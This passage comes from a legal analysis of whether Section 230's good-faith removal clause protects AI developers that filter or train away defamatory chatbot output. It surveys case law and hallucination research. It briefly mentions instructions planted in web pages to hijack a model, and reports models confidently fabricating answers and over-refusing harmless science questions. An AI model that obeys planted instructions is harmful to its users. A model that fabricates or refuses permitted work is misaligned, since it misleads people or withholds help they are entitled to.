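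## What courts require for good faith

Even if a judge agrees that false speech is "otherwise objectionable", the developer must have restricted it "in good faith". Section 230 does not define the phrase, and Brannon and Holmes find that trial courts have interpreted it in several ways. Some ask only whether the company sincerely objected to the material. Others look for a hidden motive, such as hurting a competitor, or for signs that the company treated similar material differently. Appeals courts have said little about the requirement, so most of the law comes from trial judges, whose rulings do not bind one another.

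The stage at which a judge rules can matter as much as the test the judge applies. A defendant can start by filing a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would make a valid claim. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and answer questions under oath in discovery. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants if the evidence leaves no important fact in dispute. Otherwise the case goes to trial.

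### Sincere objections to bulk email

Several companies that won early were blocking bulk email. The marketing company e360Insight sued Comcast for blocking most or all of its messages to Comcast's customers. According to Next TV's *Comcast Wins Ruling Against 'Spammer'*, e360 said the recipients had all signed up for the messages. Chicago IP Litigation's *Section 230 gives filtering ISPs absolute immunity* (2008) reports that Comcast won judgment on the pleadings, which a judge decides from both sides' opening papers. Judge James Zagel wrote that a company that blocks something by mistake is not liable if it acted in good faith. e360 also complained that Comcast had singled it out, but Zagel did not think that was enough to suggest bad faith. In 2000, a California court had taken a similar view of mistakes in *MAPS v. Black Ice*, which Goldman summarizes as protecting good-faith blocking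 "even if misapplied".

Holomaxx Technologies, which sent millions of emails a day for its clients, sued Yahoo and Microsoft for filtering many of them. It accused Yahoo of using "cheap and ineffective technologies" to save money. In March 2011 Judge Jeremy Fogel dismissed the claims against Yahoo but let Holomaxx try again, and he did much the same in the Microsoft case. *Bulk Emailers (Mostly) Lose Three 47 USC 230(c)(2) Rulings* (Goldman, 2011) quotes his reasons in the Yahoo case: Holomaxx had offered no facts to show that the filter was faulty and had not identified an industry standard that Yahoo failed to meet.

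Holomaxx amended its complaints. At the next hearing, Fogel asked Holomaxx's lawyer for his "absolute best argument" that the companies had acted in bad faith. The lawyer replied that Holomaxx was a competitor and that the companies were stonewalling it, according to Word to the Wise's *Amendment was futile* (2011). Fogel permanently dismissed both cases that August.

A lawyer's comment in Word to the Wise's *Robust protection under the CDA* (2011) describes Fogel's standard as subjective, meaning the plaintiff must show what the company actually thought, not just that a reasonable company would have filtered better. Fogel's earlier remark about an industry standard fits poorly with this, since a company can sincerely want to block spam and still run a bad filter.

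The subjective approach helps AI developers, because a developer with a clumsy or outdated filter has acted in good faith if its staff honestly wanted to stop false accusations. The accountant might still prove negligence, because good faith in filtering is a lower standard than reasonable care.

### Pretext, money and competition

A plaintiff can answer a defendant's claim of sincerity by arguing that the stated objection was not the real one. In *Smith v. Trusted Universal Standards*, Smith, representing himself, sued Comcast, his internet provider, for blocking his emails. According to Goldman's *Internet Access Provider & Blocklist Publishers Denied 230(c)(2) Immunity for Anti-Spam Efforts*, Smith alleged that Comcast had told him it did not mind the emails. He said the real reason for the block was that he had not paid for a higher level of service.

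In May 2010 a federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss Smith's case against Comcast under the removal clause because, if his account was true, Comcast was not objecting to anything in the emails. In 2011 the court added that Comcast's failure to answer his repeated requests for an explanation could also suggest bad faith. Fedder cites the case as a rare ruling that a company acted in bad faith, but in 2010 the court had only assumed that Smith's account was true. Goldman thought the 2010 decision was wrong and that the court had been too cautious because Smith had no lawyer.

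A California judge allowed a similar claim in *Darnaa v. Google* (2016). The plaintiff alleged that YouTube had removed her music video to punish her for working with a competitor instead of buying Google's advertising. The judge wrote that a provider "must actually believe that the material is objectionable for the reasons it gives". The judge in an earlier case, *Langdon v. Google* (2007), was more lenient. Langdon said Google had given false reasons for refusing his advertisements, but the judge ruled for Google because it had evidently found the advertisements objectionable anyway.

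*e-ventures v. Google* got further than most of these cases. The plaintiff, e-ventures, worked in search engine optimization, which means helping websites appear higher in search results. Google removed e-ventures' websites from its results, saying they were spam that broke its guidelines. e-ventures said Google's real motive was to protect its advertising revenue. When Google sought summary judgment in 2017, a federal judge in Florida found enough evidence of an anticompetitive motive to leave the question of good faith for trial. There was no trial because the judge also held that the First Amendment protects Google's decisions about search results, much as it protects a newspaper editor's choices.

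In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff whose competitor has blocked its product can make the same argument under *Enigma* without having to address good faith.

### Unequal treatment

A company that removes one person's material but leaves up similar material from someone else may be biased, or it may have missed the other material. For a short time, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, settled the question of whether this shows bad faith in favor of companies. Vimeo had told James Domen, a California pastor, and his organization, Church United, that five of their videos broke its rule against promoting efforts to change people's sexual orientation. When they left the videos up, Vimeo deleted the account. They sued for discrimination based on religion and sexual orientation, and argued that Vimeo had acted in bad faith because similar videos by other people were still available.

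A trial judge dismissed *Domen v. Vimeo* in January 2020 under both the publisher clause and the removal clause. In March 2021 the Second Circuit affirmed under the removal clause. It said that leaving other videos up did not show bad faith, since Congress had meant to protect services that remove some offensive material but not all of it. That reasoning could have helped AI developers, because no filter catches everything. But the court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. It issued a revised opinion in July 2021, then replaced that in September with a short, non-precedential order that ruled for Vimeo because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged discrimination. The March opinion's statements about good faith are therefore no longer law.

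Fedder, who was a law student when he wrote his article, thinks the lack of a settled test leaves too much to each judge's values. He wants an objective test taken from contract law, under which a company acts in good faith if it applies its policy "neutrally and consistently" to comparable posts. He reasons that a social network's terms of service are a contract with its users, and that courts add unwritten promises to contracts when the deal would make little sense without them. In a 1917 New York case, the fashion designer Lady Duff-Gordon had given a man the exclusive right to market her name. He had not expressly promised to make any effort, but the court held that he had implicitly promised to make a reasonable one. Fedder argues that nobody would join Twitter if they expected it to enforce its rules only against some people.

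Fedder applies his test to Twitter's decision in October 2020 to block a New York Post article about Hunter Biden under its policy on hacked materials. Twitter had not blocked a New York Times article about Donald Trump's tax returns. Fedder thinks the policy, read literally, covered both articles, but he finds it so vague and contradictory that Twitter may not have acted in bad faith. If his test gives no clear answer in his main example, it would not remove much of the uncertainty he complains about.

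It also fits the statute poorly, because the removal clause protects users of a service as well as providers. It can cover a blogger who deletes comments and has no terms of service with anyone. The person suing, the accountant, has no contract with the AI company; the bank manager has one. Courts have so far shown little interest in making consistency the test. In *Spy Phone Labs v. Google* (2016), a trial judge suggested that selective enforcement would not be enough by itself to show bad faith.

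### The Gmail spam filter

*Republican National Committee v. Google* is a closer comparison for AI developers than a case about a moderator deleting a video, because software made the decisions. The Committee sued Google in October 2022 for political discrimination. It alleged that at the end of each month that year, when its fundraising usually did best, Gmail sent its emails to users' spam folders, and that it lost hundreds of thousands of dollars in donations as a result.

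The RNC's best evidence was a North Carolina State University study that found Gmail had marked 67.6% of Republican campaign emails as spam, compared with 8.2% of Democratic ones. Judge Daniel Calabretta nevertheless dismissed the case in August 2023, calling it "relatively close" in an order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Rejects RNC's Lawsuit Claiming Google Discriminatorily Treated RNC's Email as Spam*. The researchers had written that they had no reason to believe the bias was deliberate. Outlook and Yahoo marked more Democratic emails as spam, though by a smaller margin. Gmail's filter also reacted faster to its users' behavior than theirs did, which could explain the difference without any political motive.

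The Committee's own experiment had damaged its case. It sent two versions of an email that differed only in their links to its donation page. One version reached inboxes at a normal rate, while almost all copies of the other went to spam. If Gmail had been blocking Republicans, both should have gone to spam. Calabretta also noted that Google had spent nearly a year advising the Committee on how to reach inboxes, which he considered inconsistent with bad faith.

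The Committee then amended its complaint to say that the problem had stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more email than before. In July 2024 Calabretta changed his mind about good faith, writing that there might be a technical explanation, but that the timing and the lack of a clear reason for the monthly pattern made bad faith plausible "at this early stage". Goldman complains in *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection* that an "unproven hypothesis" is now enough to defeat a removal-clause defense on a motion to dismiss.

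Google won anyway, because Calabretta found no valid claim under state law. The Ninth Circuit affirmed on state-law grounds in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) and did not discuss Section 230. The judges did say that making Google owe senders a duty of care could deter "beneficial spam filtering activity".

The 2023 ruling helps AI developers because it treats lopsided results from an automated system as weak evidence of motive. The 2024 ruling is less favorable because developers often correct a model soon after someone complains, and a plaintiff could now cite the quick correction as a sign that the earlier behavior was deliberate. Rule 407, the evidence rule on later repairs, might keep that argument out of a trial, but it does not restrict what a plaintiff can allege in a complaint.

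### Why defendants prefer the publisher clause

Good faith depends on what people at the company were thinking, and the evidence is likely to be in their emails. A judge can often apply the publisher clause, by contrast, by reading the complaint, which usually shows who wrote the material and what the plaintiff wants the company to pay for. The company's motives are irrelevant under that clause, as the Ninth Circuit confirmed in *Fyk v. Facebook*.

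Defendants therefore tend to choose the publisher clause even when defending a removal. In *Weiss v. Google*, decided in March 2026, a California appeals court used it to protect Google's suspension of a man's advertisements for financial services "regardless of the reason". A month later, in *Tate v. Meta*, a federal judge in California used it against plaintiffs who said Meta had not applied its terms neutrally when it banned them, according to Goldman's *Meta Defeats Two More Account Termination/Content Removal Lawsuits*. A Texas court also applied the clause in X's favor in a suit over suppressed posts.

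*Thompson v. The Meet Group*, decided in Pennsylvania on the same day as *Weiss*, went differently. Thompson said that Tagged, a social network, had deactivated his livestreaming account and stolen $10,000 from him. The judge would not apply the removal clause on a motion to dismiss, because the complaint did not establish why Tagged had disabled the account or what Thompson had posted. The judge also thought the alleged theft might rule out good faith. Tagged won on other grounds. Goldman's *Section 230's Application to Account Terminations, CSAM, and More* advises defendants in such cases to rely on the publisher clause instead.

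Judges have disagreed about who has to supply the facts about good faith. Zagel in 2008 and Calabretta in 2023 expected the plaintiff to allege facts suggesting bad faith, while the judge in *Thompson* expected the company to establish its reasons. An AI developer might win early under the first approach but would usually have to go through discovery under the second, because a complaint rarely explains why the defendant built its filter.

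A developer cannot rely on the publisher clause, as Goldman advises, if its model invented the accusation, because that clause covers only other people's information. In his post on the 2024 Gmail ruling, Goldman says the removal clause can fill this gap, as the judges did in *Barnes*. He was discussing email and social media, but the point also applies to chatbots. The developer is then left with the removal clause, whose requirements take longer to prove.

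The companies that failed to establish good faith in *e-ventures*, *Thompson* and the 2024 Gmail ruling all won for other reasons. The plaintiffs wanted things the law rarely guarantees, such as a place in search results or a social media account. The accountant has an ordinary defamation claim, so a developer that loses on good faith may have no other defense as strong as those companies had.

### *California v. Meta*

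The Ninth Circuit has since made it harder to correct a trial judge's mistake about Section 230 before trial. In thousands of lawsuits, states, school districts and individuals accuse Meta and other companies of designing social media that addicts children. The trial judge ruled that Section 230 blocked some claims but let others continue, and Meta appealed immediately.

A party in federal court can normally appeal only at the end of the case. Under an exception called the collateral order doctrine, it can appeal immediately if a ruling conclusively decides an important question that is separate from the merits and that an appeals court could not effectively review later. Meta argued that Section 230 gives companies a right not to be sued. If it does, an appeal after trial would come too late to protect that right.

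On 10 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously rejected this argument in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* and dismissed the appeal. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that Section 230 provides only a defense to liability, not immunity from suit. Immunity from suit spares a defendant the trial itself, while an appeals court can enforce a defense to liability after the trial by reversing the judgment.

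Meta relied on Section 230's provision that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state laws. It argued that the first half must bar the lawsuit itself, because otherwise the second half would be redundant. Nguyen replied that the sentence only gives Section 230 priority over state law. "Cause of action" might refer to suits for an injunction and "liability" to damages, and Congress sometimes repeats itself to be safe. When Congress wants to prevent a trial, it says so clearly, as in an antitrust law that grants a "right not to bear the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016.

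Companies can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a case under Section 230, but they no longer have a right to appeal immediately if the judge refuses. They can ask the judge for permission to appeal early, but the judge in the Meta litigation had already denied such a request for an earlier ruling.

In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) warns that small services may delete users' posts rather than pay for years of litigation. She criticizes the judges for ignoring a passage in *Roommates.com*, where the majority of a larger, eleven-judge panel of the same court said Section 230 protects websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the plaintiffs, welcomed the decision and titled its 2026 piece *Ninth Circuit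 Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses*.

An AI developer that relies on the removal clause probably loses less from this decision than a social network does. Government officials are immune from suit in many civil rights cases, but in *Johnson v. Jones* (1995) the Supreme Court held that even they cannot immediately appeal a finding that the evidence leaves a factual dispute for trial. A developer whose good faith was in dispute would therefore probably have had to wait until final judgment to appeal anyway.

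The decision does more damage when the trial judge makes a legal mistake. If a judge held, for instance, that the removal clause never covers a company's own output, the developer would have to go through discovery and perhaps a trial before it could ask the Ninth Circuit to apply the contrary passage in *Barnes*. By Cistulli's estimates, that could cost more than $500,000. Many companies would settle first, so appeals courts may take a long time to decide whether the clause covers AI output.

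### Whether a libel shows bad faith

These cases give little support to Baughman's claim that an allegation of libel would itself undermine good faith. Calabretta required the Republican National Committee to allege facts from which he could infer a bad motive, rather than just accuse the defendant of bad faith. The judges in *e360* and *Deutsch v. Microsoft* (2023) did not treat a mere mistake as bad faith, and a developer who filters honestly but misses a libel has also made a mistake.

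*Thompson* comes closest to supporting the accountant, because the judge thought that separate wrongdoing, the alleged theft, might defeat the defense. But the alleged theft could explain the restriction, since a company that has taken a user's money has a reason to lock him out. The libel of the accountant does not explain why the company blocked false accusations against other people.

To show bad faith, the accountant would need facts such as emails showing that the company turned off the filter for his name after he criticized the company, or that it built the filter only to impress regulators and knew it did nothing. Facts like these would be good evidence of bad faith whether or not the output was libelous.

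### Accuracy, brand and politics

A developer that filters for accuracy has the strongest claim to good faith. If its staff check accusations of theft against court records and block the false ones, they plainly object to the material for the reason they give. The developer would also keep its protection if the filter blocked a true report by mistake. Fedder's test would be harder to pass, because a language model may withhold an accusation against one accountant and then produce one against another when the question is worded slightly differently. A judge applying his test would have to look at the developer's policy as well as its results.

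Proving good faith may still expose the developer to punitive damages. The best evidence would be the instructions the developer gave its raters and the notes they wrote about particular answers. The accountant wants the same documents because they could show that the developer knew the accusation was false, which he needs to prove to get punitive damages.

A developer might block false accusations because they embarrass it or worry its customers. This commercial motive is compatible with a sincere objection. Prodigy, whose case prompted Section 230, also removed posts to protect its family-oriented image. The developer's position would be weaker if it blocked falsehoods only about companies that bought its services, because it would seem, like Comcast in Smith's account, not to mind the material as long as someone paid. It would also struggle if it labeled accurate criticism of its own products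 "misinformation", because the stated reason would be false. Blocking favorable answers about a rival's chatbot would suggest the anticompetitive motive that troubled the judges in *e-ventures* and *Enigma*.

The tests differ most in political cases. A developer's chatbot might rarely repeat false accusations against Democrats but often repeat them against Republicans. Under the 2023 Gmail ruling, this difference alone would not show bad faith, since the training data might explain it. If the developer had promised neutrality but privately told its raters to be stricter about one party, it would fail the pretext test. An openly partisan developer might pass that test, because it would honestly object to the material and say why. It might even pass Fedder's test, which depends on a promise of neutrality that it would never have made.

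Motive may be easier to prove against an AI developer than it was against Google over its spam filter. The Republican National Committee had to infer bias from patterns in how often Google marked its emails as spam. A plaintiff who accuses a developer of building political bias into its model, as Starbuck accuses Google, can ask in discovery for the developer's written instructions to raters about which answers to prefer.

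## Which ways of reducing false output restrict access to material

The removal clause protects only actions "to restrict access to or availability of material", so a developer can act in good faith against speech that any judge would call objectionable and still fall outside it. Blocking an answer before a user sees it fits those words easily, but training a model to write such answers rarely, which is how human feedback works, fits poorly. No court appears to have decided which AI methods qualify, so for now the answer depends on comparing the statute's words with how each method works.

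### What counts as restricting access

On a strict reading, Section 230(c)(2) covers a company's action only if it keeps existing material from someone. A school restricts access in this sense when it locks a novel in a cupboard, but not when it teaches pupils to write politely and they never write rude essays. On a looser reading, whatever a chatbot is likely to write is "available" to its users, so making a false accusation less likely reduces its availability.

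The ordinary sense of "material" favors the strict reading. Brannon and Holmes describe Section 230(c)(2) as covering only "good-faith takedowns of objectionable material", and nobody can take down a sentence that does not exist. The next section of the U.S. Code uses similar language. It is a 1998 law against showing pornography to children, which courts kept from taking effect. It gave a defense to websites that had "restricted access by minors", for instance by asking for a credit card or an adult access code. Both methods block access to a page that already exists. The 1998 law is only modest evidence of what Congress meant in 1996, though.

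The strict reading seems better, though a developer could make two arguments for the looser one. Congress added "or availability of" to the August 1995 draft, and courts try to give every phrase some effect. The clause also protects "any action" taken "to restrict", which describes an aim and leaves the method open. But the added words more obviously apply to deletion. A service that puts a post behind an age check restricts access to it, while one that deletes the post ends its availability to everyone. The phrase can therefore have an effect without covering sentences that nobody has written.

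### Filtering the training data

A developer trains its model on far more documents than people could read, so it uses software to remove unwanted ones in bulk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company filters its training data to reduce personal information and uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to help keep out harmful material. A developer could drop websites known for hoaxes in the same way.

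Training documents are existing material, mostly written by other people. But leaving a page out of the training data does not stop anyone from reading it on the web, and a chatbot's users never had access to the training data. The developer would have to argue that a model gives people access to the material it learned from. That argument works best for passages the model would have repeated word for word, which Henderson and colleagues say happens more often with text that appears frequently in the data. It fails for an accusation the model invented, because no page contained it.

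Filtering does not prevent invention either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model trained only on true text would still produce errors. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. They compare writing valid statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting, because one can check whether the model gives a statement a probability above a certain cutoff. If the training data do not allow good sorting, they do not allow error-free writing either:

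error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and ordinary training keeps it small. The middle term is also tiny, because a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. If the data contain nothing about the birthday, any attempt to sort true dates from false ones will be wrong about half the time, and twice that error rate is close to 100%.

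Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a baseline model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears many times, but a private person's may appear only in an obituary. Facts about the accountant may be similarly rare, and removing personal information from the data may leave a model with even less information for answering questions about him.

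The proof covers baseline models, before any later training. Kalai and colleagues argue that false output is avoidable, contrary to a common claim. A system that looked up a fixed set of answers, did arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything, though it would be much less useful than a chatbot.

### Example answers and ratings

Training with human feedback usually begins with people writing good answers to sample questions. Software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make answers like these more likely. The model then produces several answers to the same question, and raters say which they prefer. They cannot rate millions of answers, so the developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score a rater would give.

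The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and software adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer does not need the reward model once training ends. When the bank manager asks about the accountant, the language model writes the reply using its adjusted weights, and nothing checks the reply unless the developer has added a separate filter.

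This process does involve some existing material, the false draft that a rater marks down. But the developer does not restrict access to that draft, which no customer was going to see and which the company may well keep. The training makes similar sentences less likely in later answers. On the strict reading, then, the training is outside the clause, and the example answers fit especially poorly because they add the company's own text. Variants that need fewer people are also outside it. In one that Henderson and colleagues describe, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers under a written policy, and the developer retrains it on the rewritten versions.

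This is a serious problem for Henderson and colleagues, whose argument is about companies that use human feedback to reduce false speech. They could reply that the distinction is arbitrary, because the bank manager is spared the accusation whether a filter blocks it or the model never writes it. That is a good policy argument, since a rule that protects only filtering rewards companies for catching false accusations late instead of preventing them. But courts start with a statute's words, and these words describe keeping material from people.

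Feedback works better against falsehoods that raters can recognize. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But raters cannot tell whether an accountant they have never heard of stole from clients unless they look it up. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones, and the reward model learns that preference. Reinforcement learning can then push a model towards detailed fabrications. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

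### Training a model to decline

A model that replied "I don't know" whenever it was unsure would rarely defame anyone. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They attribute this to developers tuning models to do well on tests, most of which reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A model that is 60% sure of an answer would then average 0.6 points by guessing and get zero by saying "I don't know".

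"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model in each question how confident it must be and setting the penalty to match. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right would then lose three points on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9), so the model does better by declining. The paper recommends that established benchmarks adopt this scoring, because one more specialized test of false output would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

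Developers can also reward a model during training for saying "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward determined the balance between reducing wrong answers and preserving performance.

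The same trade-off appears in commercial models. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 model, assessed in September 2026, declined factual questions without web access less often than Mythos 5, and so gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. In its July assessment of Opus 5, Anthropic had noted "a surprising number of cases" in which the model stated an answer confidently although it was unsure. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports that ten small open models wrongly committed to an answer at rates from 12.7% to 43.3%. Raising an internal setting from 1 to 3 lowered the rate in all ten, in one case from 38.0% to 14.7%, but most of the models lost nearly all of the gain at extreme values.

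A refusal looks more like a restriction than ordinary training does, because the user asks for something and does not get it. But when a model declines to answer a question about an accountant because it has no information about that person, it usually has not generated an accusation for the developer to withhold.

The looser reading is more appealing where a refusal hides an answer that the model would readily give if the question were worded differently. Google could have made this argument about Bard's allegations against Henderson, which the chatbot withheld until the request was reworded. But Bard composed the allegations only after the second request, so a court could reasonably hold that there was nothing to restrict before then.

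### Filtering retrieved sources

When a chatbot searches the web before answering, its developer can exclude sites known for hoaxes, or rank them so low that they never reach the model. The material exists, someone else wrote it, and the developer keeps users from reaching it through the service. Google did much the same when it removed e-ventures' websites from its search results, and the parties' dispute over the removal clause was about Google's motives.

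Filtering sources should count as restricting access even though the pages stay online, because a company can restrict access without ending it. An email provider that blocks a message, for example, does not erase the sender's copy. Filtering sources therefore has a strong claim to protection, whether or not the clause covers a company's own words.

The source filter helps only with falsehoods that come from a source. If the model reads accurate pages about the accountant and adds a theft that none of them mentions, the filter can't prevent the error. Someone can also plant instructions in a page to change what the model writes. Henderson and colleagues report that security researchers did this in 2023. Excluding such a page would restrict access to it, but the developer would be objecting to a trick aimed at its software as well as to a falsehood.

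### Blocking a finished answer

An output classifier is a filter that checks each finished answer before the user sees it. OpenAI runs such classifiers on top of its models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats them as an extra layer of protection against misuse and reports how well the model resisted manipulation in tests without them.

Screening output with a classifier fits the clause best, because the false accusation already exists as text when the classifier stops it from reaching the bank manager. If a company had to publish something before it could restrict access to it, screening in advance would get no protection. Yet Prodigy's software also screened posts for offensive language, and Congress put "blocking and screening" in the section's title. Both facts weigh against the objection that the text existed for only a moment and nobody outside the company ever had access to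 it.

The developer would still have to persuade a court that the clause covers its own output, and would cite *Barnes* for this. The Justice Department's *Ramseyer Draft Legislative Reforms to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* gives the developer a small additional argument. One provision refers to restricting "material provided by another information content provider", which shows that a drafter can easily add the limit missing from the removal clause.

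An experiment in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) illustrates the contrast with training. It compares four arrangements on 50 questions and three older OpenAI models, in 600 trials. In the first, the model works normally. In the second, an instruction tells it to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The third leaves the model alone but adds a gate that blocks the answer when a score passes a set threshold, and the fourth combines the instruction with the gate. The instruction changes what the model writes. The gate has the same purpose but withholds what the model has already written, so only the gate clearly restricts access to material.

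Some systems both withhold text and generate new text, by having a model check its draft and write a better one. Withholding the first draft is a restriction, but if the second draft contains a new libel, the developer cannot defend that libel as material it removed.

A classifier that screens for defamation can easily recognize that an answer accuses someone of theft, but it may not be able to tell whether the accusation is true. Henderson and colleagues found in 2023 that automated fact-checking was inconsistent. Models have improved greatly since then, but there may be no public record of the accused person's innocence. A cautious developer would therefore block true accusations along with false ones.

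### Blocks on particular names

In December 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when its answer was about to include certain names. Two of the names were Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor. Earlier versions of ChatGPT had falsely accused both men of wrongdoing. ChatGPT also stopped at "David Mayer", which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

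A block of this kind compares the text with a list and stops the answer at any match, regardless of the rest of the sentence, so it plainly restricts access. The requirement that the company consider the *material* objectionable is harder to meet. OpenAI presumably had no objection to the statement that Hood was a mayor. A court might accept that a company objects to everything its model writes about someone because it cannot trust any of it. The court could also decide that the company objects only to the false statements and blocked the rest for convenience.

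Blocking a name in a chatbot's output almost always stops a known libel, provided the model spells the name as it appears on the block list. The block also affects everyone else with that name. An accountant who asked for a block might find that the chatbot could no longer mention him to a bank manager, or to a prospective client looking for him.

### How much false output remains

OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows error rates for four of its models from 2024 and 2025 in real ChatGPT conversations where the model could browse the web.

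| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

All four could browse, so access to sources alone cannot explain why the best did so much better than the others. Even the best made a major error in about one answer in twenty.

Newer models make fewer factual errors, though the published comparisons mostly give relative error rates. In August 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of difficult prompts: typical fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had reported errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. Another AI model with web access checked the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. A month later OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made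 substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged, and was significantly less likely to repeat the specific error a user had reported.

Without web access, models do much worse on hard questions. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini made something up on around 26% of the questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA test, compared with about 75% for the older o4-mini. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of incorrect answers on a multilingual test, at 12.1%. That test takes its questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, so it covers obscure facts that models tend to get wrong.

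FActScore, which checks biographies, is the closest of these tests to the accountant's situation. OpenAI ran it and two similar tests on five of its models with browsing, and average error rates ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%. But FActScore uses people with Wikipedia articles, about whom a model can find plenty of text, and it counts a wrong graduation year the same as an invented conviction. None of these figures measures how often a chatbot falsely accuses a private person of a crime.

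The figures also compare whole models, which differ in data, feedback, refusal training and other respects. So if a developer told a court that its efforts had cut false output by 60%, these tests would not show how much of that reduction came from restricting access to material.

### When a filter withholds true criticism

Suppose a financial adviser went to prison for fraud, and someone asks a chatbot whether to trust him with their savings. If the developer has blocked all accusations of financial crime, the chatbot will not warn them about his conviction. Henderson and colleagues argue that heavier liability would encourage developers to be this cautious, but they do not measure how often developers are.

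The evidence on excessive blocking comes from subjects other than false speech. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI in June 2026, describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which hands some questions to an older model as a precaution. It did so on roughly 8% of the tasks in one broad set of benchmarks, mostly science questions. Another tester reported that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Safeguards can improve without increasing excessive blocking. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused harmless ones less often.

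The removal clause doesn't discourage overblocking, since it can cover both true and false reports, and the widow would probably have no claim against the company anyway. On the strict reading, the clause even favors blunter methods, because a classifier that blocks every accusation of fraud restricts access to material, but carefully training a model to separate real convictions from rumors does not.

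### AI that moderates users' posts

In *Ryan v. X*, Section 230 still applied even though the social network X had used AI to moderate its users' posts. The AI did the work of a human moderator, deciding what to do with posts that people had written. The statute lists "filter, screen, allow, or disallow content" among the things access software may do, so it would be odd if a company lost protection by automating moderation.

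A chatbot developer can compare its output classifier with X's moderation software, since both control whether someone sees a piece of text. The comparison is limited, because X could also rely on the publisher clause, and *Ryan* does not help a developer that has merely trained its model to write differently.

### Companies that supply filters to others

Some companies may supply safety classifiers for others to use. If one of them had built the filter that blocked the journalist's accurate book about a convicted accountant, and she sued the supplier instead of the chatbot company, the supplier would defend itself under the filtering-tools clause.

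The clause suits a supplier whose classifier examines finished answers, because the classifier is a "technical means to restrict access" to them and the supplier does not have to prove good faith. The supplier must still be a provider or user of an interactive computer service. Kaspersky met that test in *Zango* because its customers' programs connected to its update servers, so a supplier that runs the classifier on its own servers should meet it too. A supplier that sells the classifier as a file for customers to run offline might not. Under *Enigma*, a supplier would also lose protection if it blocked a competitor's material in order to hurt the competitor.

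The wording also offers some support to chatbot companies. Under the U.S. Code, the tools may go to "information content providers or others". A chatbot company is an information content provider when its model invents something, so the clause seems to allow the company that created the content to have the filters. That fits poorly with Baughman's view that Section 230(c)(2) assumes someone else's content. But Congress may have been thinking of website owners who would label their own pages so that parents' software could block them.

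A supplier of example answers or ratings has a weaker claim to immunity, because it helps a developer change what a model writes, while the filtering-tools clause refers only to restricting "access". That clause omits the words "or availability of", on which the looser reading of the removal clause depends.

The clause would help little in the accountant's own lawsuit. If he sued the supplier because its filter missed the accusation, he would be complaining about the miss, not the supply of the filter. That raises the same doubt about "on account of" as a suit against the developer. He would more naturally sue the chatbot company, which *used* the filter and would have to rely on the removal clause.

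A chatbot company could try to qualify for protection under the filtering-tools clause by giving users control of a filter, such as a setting they can turn on or off that hides any accusation the chatbot cannot link to a source. The company would then be making a filter available to "others", in line with the statute's stated policy of encouraging technologies that "maximize user control". It would not have to prove good faith if someone sued over what the setting had hidden. But users neither choose most chatbot filters nor see them operate, and Judge Fisher's worry in *Zango* was about that kind of hidden blocking.

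## Whether correcting a model has raised or lowered liability in court

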